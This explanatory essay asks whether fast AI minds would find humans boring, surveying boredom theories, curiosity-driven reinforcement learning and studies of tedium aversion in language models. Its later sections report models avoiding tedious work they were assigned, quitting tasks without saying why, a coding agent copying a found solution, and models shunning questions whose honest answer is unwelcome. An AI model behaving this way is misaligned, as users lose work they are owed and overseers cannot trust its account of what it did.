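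Researchers still disagree about this. In the same summary, Mogensen gives only a 10 to 30 per cent chance that animals differ in their rate of experience in a way that matters morally, while the researcher Jason Schukraft had given 70 per cent. Their disagreement is about how much a long wait would matter to the one who waits. A machine's behaviour may not depend on the answer, because a mind that does 100,000 seconds' worth of thinking during one human sentence has to think about something, however long the sentence feels.

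### A mind that cannot look away

A fast mind would have to wait between sentences if it ran continuously at high speed and could not pause, slow down or turn to something else. A fast emulation of a single person, with a live microphone and no control over its own hardware, might have to wait like this. At 10,000 times human speed, it would hear roughly one word per subjective hour. Because it would have human limits on attention, each new word might break its train of thought even if it tried to think about something else.

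There seems to be little reason to build such a mind for conversation, since running it through one ten-second sentence would cost about as much as running a human-speed emulation for 28 hours. People would normally run a mind at that speed to do fast work, such as controlling a machine or writing software, and that work would keep it occupied. An exception is a guard that must respond within a fraction of a millisecond to something that almost never happens. It couldn't slow down or be absent, and it might have nothing to do for what felt like years. But most of its tedium would come from the job, and talking to a person might be a relief.

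Even this mind might find something to attend to. In *Oozy Intelligence in Slow Time*, the writer Venkatesh Rao argues that patience depends on the level of detail as well as on speed. Drying paint looks dull, but an observer who could effortlessly follow the activity of its atoms would have plenty to watch. A fast listener with an hour for each word could study the speaker's breathing, pitch and face. Rao's main example is ChatGPT looking up the part numbers of cheap electronic components, a chore he had put off for a couple of years. That is evidence that machines can attend to details with little effort, but not that ChatGPT found them absorbing. A copy of a human brain is the kind of mind most likely to be trapped in a slow conversation, but it would probably have a human's limited appetite for detail, which would make it one of the least likely to enjoy the conversation in this way.

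## What is boredom for, and would a machine need it?

A long wait isn't always boring. People spend hours fishing or looking out of train windows and are sorry to stop. Whether a fast mind would find the gaps in human speech tedious depends on what causes boredom, which psychologists disagree about. Their theories describe people, but most are specific enough to imply something about a mind that runs 10,000 times as fast.

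### Theories of human boredom

John Eastwood and colleagues, in *The Unengaged Mind* (2012), define boredom as an unpleasant state in which someone wants to do something satisfying but can't engage in it. They attribute it to a failure of attention. According to LiveScience's *Why We Get Bored* (2012), a bored person has trouble attending to the thoughts or events that a satisfying activity requires, notices this, and blames their surroundings.

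On this theory, a fast mind with something to think about would not be bored between two words, however long the gap. It would be bored if it kept trying to think and failing, for example because each new word broke its train of thought. It might then blame the speaker for a dull conversation when the real cause was its own inability to listen and think about something else at the same time.

Musk's argument is closer to theories that attribute boredom to a person's surroundings. *Academic boredom(s)*, a study of boredom in education, mentions two such causes, too little stimulation and outside constraints on what a person can do. *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task* provides experimental support for the importance of stimulation. People chose repeatedly between two options, one of which came with more monotonous stimuli. They developed a bias against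 that option, and the bias was related to how bored they said they were. Their choices depended largely on the entropy, or unpredictability, of the stimuli they had experienced.

A good story carries the same average information per word at any speed. Slow speech will bore a fast mind that needs a certain amount of information per second of its own time, but it may not bore one that only needs each word to be informative.

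Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed in 2013 that boredom signals opportunity cost, the value of the best thing a person gives up by carrying on. As *Inattention over time-on-task* summarises their argument, people can do only a few things at once, so they must keep comparing the current task with the alternatives. The value of carrying on usually falls with time, while the value of switching rises. Boredom reflects this change and leads people to shift their attention.

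This theory gives the strongest reason to expect a machine to be bored, but only if the machine has to give the speaker its whole attention. At a speed ratio of 10,000, it would then give up 10,000 hours of its own work for every hour it listens. If it can work in the gaps in the conversation, it gives up only 0.06 per cent of its time in the earlier example.

A mind that could copy itself might not have to choose between conversation and other work. Say an hour of conversation is worth 1 to it, and an hour of its best other work is worth 5. A person facing the same choice can do only one, and so loses 4 by talking. A mind with a copy does both and gains 6, minus the value of the resources the copy uses. It should talk whenever those resources are worth less than 1, even if conversation isn't the best use of its time.

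If hardware is scarce, the tradeoff returns, because the copy could be doing something more valuable than talking. But the mind can calculate how much computer time the conversation takes from other work. People have no such measure for their attention, and on Kurzban's theory boredom serves as a rough substitute.

The psychologists Erin Westgate and Timothy Wilson proposed in 2018 that people get bored when they are unable or unwilling to engage with what they are doing. *Connected by Boredom* explains that, under their model, a task that seems meaningless can be boring whether it is easy or hard, and a meaningful task can be boring if it is much too easy or much too hard. *Boredom and its perceived impact in adolescents with exceptional mathematical talent* notes that a task can have both problems at once, lacking significance and offering too little stimulation.

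Speed could at most make a conversation too easy, which is different from making it pointless. A fast mind of ordinary ability would find each sentence about as demanding as a person does, and would have too little to do only while waiting for the next one. Like the nurse in the earlier example, it might be bored by someone it cared about, but it would have a reason to stay and could make the conversation more demanding by asking questions.

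Other theories focus on what boredom makes people do next. *Academic boredom(s)* also summarises the philosopher Andreas Elpidorou's view that boredom signals a need for change and can improve people's lives by prompting it. In *On the Function of Boredom* (2013), Bench and Lench propose that all emotions fade with time and that boredom then pushes people towards new goals. Their example is Alice's long fall at the start of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. She wonders what is below her, then notices the cupboards around her, and eventually imagines talking to people on the other side of the Earth.

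Alice is in much the same position as Bostrom's emulation watching the teacup fall, and passes the time in much the same way. But Bench and Lench also expect bored people to seek new experiences that are likely to be unpleasant. A machine with this kind of boredom might start a quarrel to liven up a conversation.

Most of these theorists treat boredom as a passing state that ends when a person finds something better to do. *Boredom in Psychiatric Disorders* distinguishes this state from a lasting tendency to be bored in many situations, though people with the tendency also feel the state more intensely. The argument about fast machines requires a boredom specifically with people that does not wear off, and none of the theories predicts this from speed alone.

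### Rewarding a machine for learning

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a machine counterpart of boredom in 1990. He used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Usually the designers define the reward, such as a point for getting out of a maze. If points are rare, the program gets little guidance, and random exploration becomes very inefficient, as *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) explains. An intrinsic reward, which the program gives itself, can keep it exploring between points.

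Schmidhuber's program had a world model, which predicted what the program would observe after each action, and a controller, which chose the actions. The controller earned a reward whenever the model made a mistake, so it sought out situations that the model predicted badly. As the model learned to predict them, the reward shrank and the controller moved on. Schmidhuber described the controller as getting "bored" with the old situations.

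This rule has a flaw, because some situations stay unpredictable however long the model studies them. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), Schmidhuber therefore proposed to reward the controller when the model's predictions improve. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, give a simple version of the rule:

*r* = *e*(old model) − *e*(new model)

Here *r* is the reward, and *e* is the size of the error on the latest observation. The program calculates the error twice, before and after the model learns from that observation.

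Suppose a machine is learning how long a man pauses before he answers a question, and he always pauses for eight seconds. The machine's first guess is zero, and after each answer it moves its guess halfway towards the pause it just observed.

| Answer | Guess (seconds) | Error before learning | Error after learning | Reward for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
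| 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 7.98 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

By the tenth answer, the machine has almost nothing left to learn about the pauses. Its reward is close to zero, so it will turn to anything that offers a larger one. The older rule would have a similar effect, since the error before learning also shrinks towards zero.

This calculation does not include the machine's processing speed. A faster machine might get more out of each answer before the next one arrives, but it would still have to wait for new observations. Speed matters more if the machine compares sources by how much it learns per hour of its own time. In that case, it would prefer reading books in a library to having a conversation, at least until it had read them all.

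Schmidhuber tested the improvement rule in an artificial world with 100 states, where some of the environment's reactions were predictable and others were random. The curious program reduced its errors on the predictable part up to ten times as fast as a program that explored at random. It concentrated on places where it could still improve, so its boredom with the other places helped make it efficient.

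In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), Schmidhuber restated the idea in terms of data compression. A program needs fewer bits to store what it can predict, so the reward can be the number of bits that learning saves. By Zheng and Meister's count, ten seconds of English narration carries about 130 bits. If a machine learned the speaker's habits and could then store the same passage in 110 bits, its reward would be 20.

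On this definition, a dark room is boring because a program soon predicts it perfectly, and a screen full of static is boring because no amount of study makes it more predictable. Schmidhuber thinks people choose music the same way, avoiding both a song they have just heard ten times and one so strange that they can find no pattern in it. He offered this mainly to explain familiar experiences, and suggested experiments to test whether people's enjoyment peaks when their predictions improve fastest.

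### The noisy TV

The flaw in the older rule is known as the noisy-TV problem. A program rewarded for wrong predictions may keep watching a television showing static, because it can never predict the next picture.

The machine from the earlier example might also meet a second man, who tosses a coin before each answer. He replies at once on heads and waits eight seconds on tails. Any guess between zero and eight seconds is wrong by an average of four. Under the older rule, the machine gets a reward of about four per answer for as long as the man keeps talking, so it soon prefers him to the man with the regular pause.

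The improvement rule should give the machine no reward for listening to the coin-tosser, because no change in its guess reduces the average error. But the rule works only if the machine measures improvement over many answers. If it checks only the latest answer, it will always seem to have improved, because it has just moved its guess towards that answer. Schmidhuber's 2008 version avoids this by testing the old and new models on everything the program has observed so far, which takes much more computation.

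Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, showed both the strength and the weakness of rewarding prediction errors. They had programs play 48 Atari games without telling them the score. One version still outscored a player making random moves in three-quarters of the games. The programs learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict well. When curious programs controlled both sides in the table-tennis game Pong, their rallies grew so long that the game software malfunctioned.

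Burda and colleagues then put programs in a maze of nine rooms with a single reward at the end. Programs with curiosity usually learned to reach it every time, while those without curiosity never found it. The researchers next added a television that the programs could switch to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically, although some programs still learned to reach the reward after long training.

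Bhaskara and Wang compared several rules on a grid of 900 squares. Each square in one half always showed the same pattern of 200 pixels, while the patterns in the other half changed at random on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the researchers measured how well each program could predict the stable half. The program that earned rewards for errors had an average error of 7.1, about the same as guessing grey for every pixel. It had spent nearly all its time with the random patterns. The simple improvement rule reduced the error to 2.9, but a program that wandered at random did better, with 2.3.

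Random wandering works well on an open grid, so this comparison puts the improvement rule at a disadvantage. Bhaskara and Wang reduced the error further, to 1.9, by having the program estimate how much of its error learning could not remove. The program earns a reward only for error above that level. For the man with the coin, the level is four seconds, so an error of four seconds earns nothing.

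A machine rewarded for its prediction errors might be fascinated by someone reading out lottery numbers and lose interest in a friend with settled habits. It might also provoke people in order to be surprised. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes an attempt to solve this "noisy-TV problem" by having programs ignore whatever they cannot affect. The solution fails if the program has a remote control for the television, and it could fail in a similar way for a machine that can unsettle people by what it says to them.

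A machine rewarded for improving its predictions would listen to a person for as long as listening improved them. It could lose interest because it already understood the person well or because it could not learn to predict them. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) points out that a program can go on learning internally before its errors start to fall. A machine that looked only at its recent errors might therefore stop listening just before it began to understand someone.

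Today's chat models mostly lack this machinery. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) finds four ingredients in the research on machine curiosity: a model that predicts the environment, updates to that model during the interaction, a reward for its improvement, and actions chosen based on that reward. A chat model's weights normally stay the same throughout a conversation. It can still improve its predictions by using what the person said earlier, which researchers call in-context learning. But *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) shows that the errors of such a learner are not generally enough to calculate a reward for improvement, because the calculation requires testing the model again on something it has already seen. An ordinary chat model therefore has no built-in signal of this kind for when a conversation has stopped teaching it anything.

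### Would any capable mind get bored?

Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile*, a 2009 essay, that a highly capable mind would not necessarily have the human form of boredom, even if boredom helps a program learn. His argument depends on the difference between terminal values, which an agent wants for their own sake, and instrumental values, which it wants as a means to something else. Exploring helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but evolution gave people a desire for novelty that persists even when novelty is of no use to them. In Yudkowsky's view, human boredom is one product of evolution among many, and most possible minds would lack it.

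Yudkowsky's standard example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Suppose it makes 100 an hour and has an idea for a better method. Testing the idea would stop production for ten hours, losing 1,000 paperclips, and there is a one in ten chance that it would add five paperclips an hour from then on. The expected gain is half a paperclip an hour, so the test is worthwhile only if the machine will run for more than 2,000 hours afterwards.

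A machine with a million hours ahead of it should test many ideas like this. As it uses up the good ones, the expected gain from the next test falls, until it should stop testing and use its best method for the rest of its existence. In a functional sense, it gets bored with research because it no longer learns anything useful from it, but it never gets bored with making paperclips.

Yudkowsky worries about the opposite of what Musk describes. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but not boredom, and that might replay one perfect experience until the end of time. He thinks losing boredom could ruin the future, and he hopes future minds will also get bored.

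Some readers of Yudkowsky's essays replied that boredom is useful for almost any goal. An efficient search moves on from places it has already covered, so any machine that is still exploring will act as if bored with them. Schmidhuber's position is compatible with this. He thinks a sufficiently general learning system would discover curiosity by itself wherever it was useful, but he recommends building it in because real machines have limited computing power and discovering it from scratch could take too long.

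The disagreement is partly about how long exploration stays worthwhile. If there were always more to discover, the paperclip machine might keep testing ideas for as long as it ran. But it would still value novelty only as a way to make more paperclips, and it would drop any research that didn't serve that goal, however interesting.

An efficient learner does seem to need to stop studying what teaches it nothing, but learning about the world is only one reason to listen to someone. A machine that answers emergency calls may learn nothing about heart attacks from its thousandth caller with chest pain, but it still needs to know where the caller lives. If the machine's goal is to help people, a repetitive conversation can be as useful to it as repetitive production is to the paperclip machine. Yudkowsky similarly argues that breathing doesn't bore people, even though it teaches them nothing,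 because everything else they do depends on it.

### The signal and the feeling

James Barrat, who wrote *Our Final Invention*, a book about the dangers of AI, calls boredom a human trait that a superintelligence would lack. This is plausible if boredom means the unpleasant feeling, but less so if it means the function of redirecting attention. Even a superintelligence would have limited resources and need some way to decide when to switch tasks.

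A machine might not need to feel bored to get the benefits of boredom. A fuel gauge does part of what hunger does, by signalling that fuel is low, without the car feeling hungry. Similarly, a machine could record how much it was learning from each activity and switch when it was learning too little. An emulation would presumably have both the function and the feeling of boredom, so it is more likely to find waiting tedious than a machine designed from scratch.

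The rewards designers choose can also make a machine act as if dullness were unpleasant. Suppose one program talking with a person gets 1 point for each interesting minute and 0 for each dull one, while another gets 0 for an interesting minute and loses 1 for a dull one. If both have to stay for an hour, they have the same reason to make it interesting, because each scores 1 point more for an interesting minute than for a dull one.

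The two programs behave differently if they can leave and earn nothing afterwards. The program that earns 0 for a dull minute will leave only if it has something better to do, but the program that loses 1 will leave even if it has nothing else to do. Burda and colleagues describe the same effect in games, where programs that receive negative rewards try to end the game quickly, while programs that earn a point for every moment of survival try to prolong it.

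A program that ends a dull conversation even when it has nothing else to do resembles a person who finds the conversation painful, although this doesn't prove that the program feels anything. An efficient learner doesn't need a penalty for dullness, because it can compare the rewards of different activities. A language model might still pick up an aversion to dull conversation from human writing, without anyone intending it.

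## Do current AI models avoid tedious work?

Many language models show tedium aversion. Given the choice, they take on less work when it is repetitive than when it is creative. This tendency is generally stronger in more capable models, but the reason for it is much less clear.

### Choosing between a short list and a long one

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models from ten developers. Each trial gave a model two versions of the same task, one with twice as many items, and the model had to pick one and do it. Three of the six tasks were tedious: converting temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius, sorting words alphabetically and writing numbers as Roman numerals. The other three were creative: writing crossword clues, one-sentence metaphors and joke meanings for acronyms. Most choices ranged from 5 items against 10 to 80 against 160, but the metaphor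 lists were shorter because metaphors take more words. Each model made 900 choices.

A model that picks the shorter list may simply dislike writing a lot. The researchers therefore compared tedious and creative tasks at the same length in tokens. Suppose a model made the following choices (the numbers are invented):

| Length of the shorter version | Chooses it when the task is tedious | Chooses it when the task is creative |
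|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 50% | 50% |
| 100 tokens | 70% | 55% |
| 200 tokens | 85% | 60% |
| 400 tokens | 95% | 65% |
| Average | 75% | 57.5% |

The tedium gap is the difference between the two averages, here 0.175. A model that avoided all long answers equally would have a gap of zero.

Wang and colleagues used smooth curves instead of four separate points. For each model and task, they fitted

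*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*a* + *b* log₂ *T*))

where *P* is the probability of choosing the shorter version, *T* is the length of that version in tokens, and *a* and *b* are numbers chosen to fit the data. If *b* is positive, the model turns to the shorter version more often as the lists get longer. The researchers then took the average height of each curve, leaving out the shortest and longest tenth of the lengths, and subtracted the creative result from the tedious one.

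Among the nine models that always reason before answering, the gap rose steeply with capability, as scored by Artificial Analysis. The correlation was 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, and chance would produce one that strong only about one time in a hundred. Among the nine models that did not reason, the correlation was 0.58, which chance would produce about one time in ten. It fell to 0.28 when calculated from the models' rank order instead of the size of the differences between them. The trend is fairly well supported for reasoning models and doubtful for the others. It also depends somewhat on which models are included, since the correlation without Google's three Gemini models was 0.49 across the rest.

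The two groups also differed in which choices produced the gap. More capable non-reasoning models chose the short version of tedious tasks more often. More capable reasoning models did too, but they also chose the long version of creative tasks more often, so part of their gap reflects a stronger preference for creative work. A general reluctance to write doesn't explain either pattern, because more capable models tended to write longer essays when Wang and colleagues let them write about anything they liked.

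This is a mild form of avoidance. A model that picks 80 temperature conversions over 160 still does 80. Even a perfectly helpful assistant had no reason to do the other 80, because nobody needed them. The researchers also did not offer people the same choices, and most people would presumably pick the shorter list of Roman numerals too, perhaps more often than any of the models.

### Favourite questions and favourite askers

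When the 20 models could write about anything, they mostly wrote alike. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the 20, classed 336 of the 400 essays as contemplative, and memory and attention were among the most common subjects. The researchers then gave a model such essays and had it write Quora-style questions that might have prompted them. Twenty of these "leisure" questions competed with 180 questions that people had really asked. As before, the models had to answer whichever question they picked.

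The leisure questions ranked highest for nearly every model, often by hundreds of Elo points. (Elo is a rating system from chess, in which a 200-point lead means winning about three times out of four.) Requests to explain a concept or fix a problem came next. Requests for recommendations or ethical judgements ranked low for all 20 models.

"Leisure" is a generous label for these questions, since one of them asks what is so special about fungi, which any curious person might want to know. The researchers built the questions from text that models write when left alone, so a model may choose them because it is already most inclined to write that kind of answer. Style may also affect the choice, since a model wrote the leisure questions and people wrote the others, although the researchers told the model to imitate casual human writing.

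Wang and colleagues also found that models were more likely to choose questions that were well written or had a distressed tone. They had a weaker preference for sophisticated askers over naive ones. They strongly avoided obscene questions, and they avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. An unwelcome answer lowered a question's rating by 310 Elo points, enough to lose about six times out of seven against an otherwise similar question. These results depend on the 20 models' own labels, which agreed only moderately on how distressed or sophisticated an asker was.

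The preference for distressed askers does not fit the idea that models turn away from needy people. The preference for sophisticated, well-written questions fits Musk's picture a little better. If models could choose whom to help, people who express themselves badly might wait longer, but at present a chatbot normally answers whoever writes to it.

### Claude's preferences in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports how the company tested the model, describes an aversion to tedium noticed while reviewing training data. The model sometimes avoided tasks that required a lot of counting by hand or similar repetitive effort. This goes further than picking the shorter of two lists, because the model was avoiding work it was supposed to do. Anthropic thought the aversion was unlikely to be a major problem for the model's welfare, but noted that people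 often use Claude for laborious jobs. It planned to monitor whether Claude finds such tasks unrewarding in themselves and hoped to reduce the aversion.

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported a much larger test of preferences. Anthropic had the model choose between tasks in pairs drawn from a set of 3,600, most of them based on real requests, and ranked the tasks by its choices. Another model scored each task for difficulty, from 0 (looking up a one-word answer) to 10 (original research), and for agency, roughly how much freedom the task gives the model doing it.

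Mythos Preview had a stronger preference for difficult tasks than any earlier Claude model in the comparison, and it was the only one with a statistically significant preference for high agency. The difficult tasks also tended to be novel and complex, so Anthropic interprets the result as a preference for substantial over trivial work. For example, the model's preference for designing new languages was much weaker when the researchers reduced the task to making a simple vocabulary list.

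The model did not always prefer the tasks it considered most useful. Its ranking of tasks by helpfulness had a correlation of only 0.48 with its ranking by preference, while the rankings from other wordings of the question correlated with each other at 0.73 to 0.89. In one case, it chose to develop an artwork about the senses of a non-human animal rather than a cheap water filter, even though it considered the filter more useful. A model like this might neglect useful but dull work if it were free to choose.

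But interesting work and concern for people often went together. One of Mythos Preview's highest-rated tasks was to help a worried owner understand a dog's abnormal blood tests before calling the vet. Another was to advise an employee who had found evidence of fraud in a drug trial. The lowest-rated examples that Anthropic lists were harmful tasks, such as secretly wrecking a customer's car, and none was listed for being dull.

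Anthropic also used tools called probes to measure how active certain patterns inside the model were just before it began each task. Each pattern corresponds to an emotion word. The more active the pattern for "indifferent" was, the less the model tended to prefer the task (a correlation of −0.61 with the task's rating). The correlation was −0.54 for both "resigned" and "docile", and +0.50 for "awestruck". "Bored" was among the most negative only when the researchers asked the model to pick the more helpful task, with a correlation of −0.56.

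Here "indifferent" describes a reaction to a task, not a lack of concern for people's interests. The probes also seem to track excitement more than pleasure. Across four Claude models, preferred tasks were associated with intense emotions that were not consistently pleasant. For Claude Haiku 4.5, "exasperated" was among the emotions most strongly associated with preferred tasks. On this evidence, the models choose tasks that engage them, not necessarily tasks they enjoy.

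Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June, used a better method. Difficult tasks differ from easy ones in many ways, so the company varied one property of the same request at a time. Mythos 5 had a slightly stronger preference for difficulty than Mythos Preview, although it liked the hardest tasks less. Its preference for inventing things over looking them up, however, kept rising to the top of the scale. Every model preferred a slightly warm request to an insulting or gushing one.

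The same card warns that probes also respond to the surface meaning of a text. A task may therefore activate the pattern for "indifferent" because it mentions dull things, whatever the model's attitude. In one case, a probe for "feeling bored" unexpectedly picked out a coding agent that was copying a finished solution it had found in the project's files. Perhaps a bored model cuts corners, or perhaps the pattern has little to do with boredom, but one case is not enough to decide between these explanations.

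Anthropic also found cases in which Mythos 5 stopped working on a task without mentioning fatigue or a shortage of tokens, although its internal activity pointed to one or the other. This finding relies on a tool that translates internal activity into short English descriptions, and Anthropic cautions that the descriptions can be fabricated.

Tedious work does not appear to upset these models much. Mythos Preview showed signs of negative emotion in 1 to 2 per cent of cases in ordinary use, almost always when it was failing at a task and most often when the user was also criticising it. Some of Anthropic's own users also reported that the model had refused to continue with a task, but the reason it gave was difficulty, not tedium. The company's monitoring for emotion missed these refusals, and it might also miss boredom, which is usually less visible than frustration.

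### Asking models how motivated they are

A simpler method is to ask the models. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) had five older models, including GPT-4o, rate their motivation for a wide range of tasks from 0 to 100. The models generally gave programming tasks high ratings, and they gave repetitive or exhausting tasks low ones. Their answers were similar when asked again.

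The ratings also predicted behaviour. In separate sessions, the models chose between two tasks and did the one they chose. When a model chose the same task both times it saw a pair, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average than the other. Models also did somewhat better work on tasks they rated highly, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.41 between motivation and quality.

However, low motivation isn't always a response to tedium. One of the repetitive tasks was to count from one to a billion. At four tokens per number and 50 tokens per second, counting that high would take about two and a half years, so a low rating could mean that the model can't do it.

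Eleos AI Research, which studies AI welfare, was more sceptical after interviewing Mythos Preview for Anthropic. It found that the model's stated preferences among harmless tasks only weakly predicted its choices. This may be compatible with the results of Nahum and colleagues, who used different models and included some absurdly extreme tasks. A choice between explaining some code and counting to a billion is easier to predict than a choice between two reasonable requests.

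A model's reports of unpleasantness also depend heavily on suggestion. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) had four models submit data to a system that rejected every attempt and added a new requirement each time. With every action, the model rated how unpleasant its state was, from 1 to 7. It could also use a tool described as clearing its internal state and restoring it to neutral, but the tool did nothing.

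After using this tool, the models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average, although they were no closer to finishing. A tool described as only checking whether the system was working had a much smaller effect. In further tests, the tool's description mattered more than the message it returned, and telling the models to ignore such language did not remove the effect. Szeider allows that the ratings might accurately reflect an internal state that words can change, but either way they do not reliably track how the task is going.

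Reports of boredom may be just as easy to influence. Someone who asks a chatbot how it endures the endless wait for slow humans to finish a sentence has already suggested that it is bored.

### Why would a model avoid tedium?

Models may have learned to avoid tedium by imitating people, since complaints about dull chores in their training text could affect their choices as well as their words. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of a model on invented documents about chatbot users, then gave the copies a version of Wang and colleagues' choice test in which tasks benefited different parties. The original model scored 1.57, a clear preference for helping the user over someone else. A copy trained on documents saying that users mostly exploit others scored 0.15, close to no preference.

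This experiment changed what the model had read about users, so it does not show that complaints about chores cause tedium aversion. Researchers could test that with the same method by training one copy of a model on text full of such complaints and another on similar text without them, then measuring each copy's tedium gap.

Another useful comparison would be with base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained to act as assistants. If imitation causes the tedium gap, base models should already have one. Wang and colleagues could not check this because they had no access to the base versions of the models they tested. Imitation also doesn't obviously explain why the gap grows with capability, unless more capable models pick up more of people's habits.

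Later training, in which developers reward good answers, could also cause the aversion. Wang and colleagues doubt this, because developers want models to do tedious work and often reward them for it. The researchers call the aversion emergent, meaning that the aims of training don't easily explain it.

However, training could make a model averse to tedious work even if no developer wanted that. These are guesses, but a model that earned many of its rewards on difficult problems might come to favour such problems, as Mythos Preview does, and a model that learned to write a short program for every repetitive job might resist counting by hand.

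Models might also be avoiding mistakes. Unlike the metaphors and joke acronyms, each temperature conversion in the experiment has a single right answer, and models had to give it without showing their working. If a model gets each conversion right 99 per cent of the time, it has a 45 per cent chance of a perfect list of 80 but only a 20 per cent chance of a perfect list of 160. A model trying to produce a perfect list would have a good reason to choose the shorter one, even if it found the work interesting.

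Nahum and colleagues provide some support for this. When they asked models to break down their motivation, the answers fell into two groups. One covered interest, challenge and value, and the other covered how well the model thought it could do the task and how much it feared the task. Both groups predicted overall motivation, the first more strongly.

But more capable models should make fewer mistakes. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, the chances of a perfect list are 92 per cent for 80 items and 85 per cent for 160, so a model has much less reason to choose the shorter one. If models were only avoiding mistakes, we would expect the tedium gap to shrink with capability, unless more capable models are also better at foreseeing mistakes. Instead, the gap grows. Mythos Preview's preference for difficult tasks, where failure is more likely, also counts against this explanation. Researchers could test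 it with a task that is dull but almost impossible to get wrong, such as copying a list of words.

Finally, models may have a real preference against tedious work. This is compatible with the other explanations, because a preference can be real whatever caused it. People, too, acquire tastes through imitation and reward. If a preference is just a stable tendency to choose one thing over another, the experiments are reasonable evidence that some models have one.

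There is less evidence that the preference is strong. The models gave up nothing by choosing the shorter list. A better test would measure what a model will give up to avoid tedium, such as a task it likes or the chance to help someone. Wang and colleagues mention that Zhou and Ackerman tried using models' preferences as an incentive to work harder, with no reliable effect. By contrast, a person who hated filing would probably work faster if promised they would never have to do it again.

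### Tedious tasks and slow people

All these experiments vary the kind of task but not the speed of the person who sets it. In the main experiment, the model received both lists at once, and the tedious part was what it then had to write. By contrast, someone who says one sentence an hour gives a model very little to read or write, so a model that avoided only repetitive output might prefer that person to a fast talker with a long list of temperatures.

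A direct test of Musk's claim would keep the words the same and change only their timing. Researchers could have one simulated person send a question all at once and another send the same question a few words at a time, with hours between messages. They would then let the model choose which of the two to talk to next, and hold it to the choice. An ordinary chat model does not run between messages, so it would need timestamps to notice the delay. The slow person would also send more messages, so the test would need a third person who sends the same fragments in quick succession. If models avoided the slow person more than the third, they would be responding to slowness itself. Anthropic has run a test in which a user repeatedly sends only "hi", but that conversation is dull rather than slow.

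## How do AI models behave when a conversation is dull?

A person who sends a chatbot only the word "hi", over and over, is a very dull conversation partner. After the first few messages, the model can predict the next one with near certainty. If it gives each new "hi" a 99 per cent chance, each message carries about 0.015 bits of information. A hundred such messages contain about as much information as a letter and a half of ordinary English, by Zheng and Meister's way of counting.

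### A hundred greetings

Anthropic describes how several versions of Claude responded to a user who kept sending greetings. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became irritated and warned that it would stop responding if the user continued. When the user did, it replied "No response", because a chat model still has to write something. Claude Opus 3 treated the exchange as a meditative ritual and told the user they were free to move on whenever they were ready. Opus 4 gave a fun fact about each number as the count of greetings rose, and Opus 4.6 wrote musical parodies.

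Sonnet 3.5 appeared to lose patience and withdrew, which is close to what Musk predicts. But Anthropic calls these early tests anecdotal and one-off, so the same model might react differently if tested again.

Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic tested this way at scale, and its conversations followed a fairly consistent course. For about seven turns, it expressed confusion and remarked on the pattern. It then settled on an activity, such as writing a serial story, a newsletter or a run of fun facts, and made it more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns, often building to a climax at a round number. In one story, eleven animals from the land of Hi-topia, including a sloth that had been trying to finish the word "hi" for some time, set out to confront a villain called Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter. Eventually the replies shrank to one or two emoji, or to "hi".

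Anthropic calls the stories a self-entertainment strategy, and they resemble what Alice does to pass the time as she falls. But the model may have been entertaining the user. Someone who has said "hi" sixty times might well be enjoying the story, and Mythos Preview often urged the user to say it again. Also, once the model has started a story and promised a grand finale at number 100, the most likely continuation is more of the story.

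At other times, Mythos Preview tried to get the user to say something different, and wrote about how enthusiastically it would answer any other message. This is better evidence that it would have preferred more to work with, although it gave up nothing by saying so. The stories also often touched on loneliness or a wish to be heard. The model may have picked up these themes from the human fiction it learned to write from, where lonely characters often wait for a reply, so they aren't necessarily a complaint.

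The model's replies may have shrunk to emoji at the end because it lost interest, or because it had finished its story. Either way, it had already spent dozens of turns writing long, inventive replies to a partner who offered almost nothing. This is evidence against the idea that a capable model must quickly withdraw from a dull person. We can infer less about what the model would do with a choice, because no more interesting request was available. Given its preference for substantial tasks, it would probably have chosen almost anything else.

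### Talking to a copy

If people were tedious mainly because they were slow, a model should do better with a partner of its own speed. Bostrom suggested that fast minds might mainly spend time with one another. For each model, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns between copies of that model, which were told that they could act freely.

| Model | Most common subject | A common way to end |
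|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Ecstatic affirmations and cosmic symbols (32%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange was a performance (46%) | Single emoji (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to finish (55%) |

Some conversations opened with a small project, such as writing a sonnet together, but the project usually faded within a few turns. The models then either signalled that the conversation should end or repeated themselves. In one conversation, two copies of Mythos Preview agreed that a message would be the last, and the next message was a turtle emoji. In a conversation from the same test of Claude Opus 4 a year earlier, Anthropic counted the same spiral emoji 2,725 times.

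So a conversation can become dull even when both partners think equally fast. However, two copies of one model are an unusually poor test of whether fast minds would interest each other, because they have the same knowledge and habits. A machine rewarded for improving its predictions, as in Schmidhuber's work, would learn little from a copy of itself. Fast minds with different histories would have more to tell each other.

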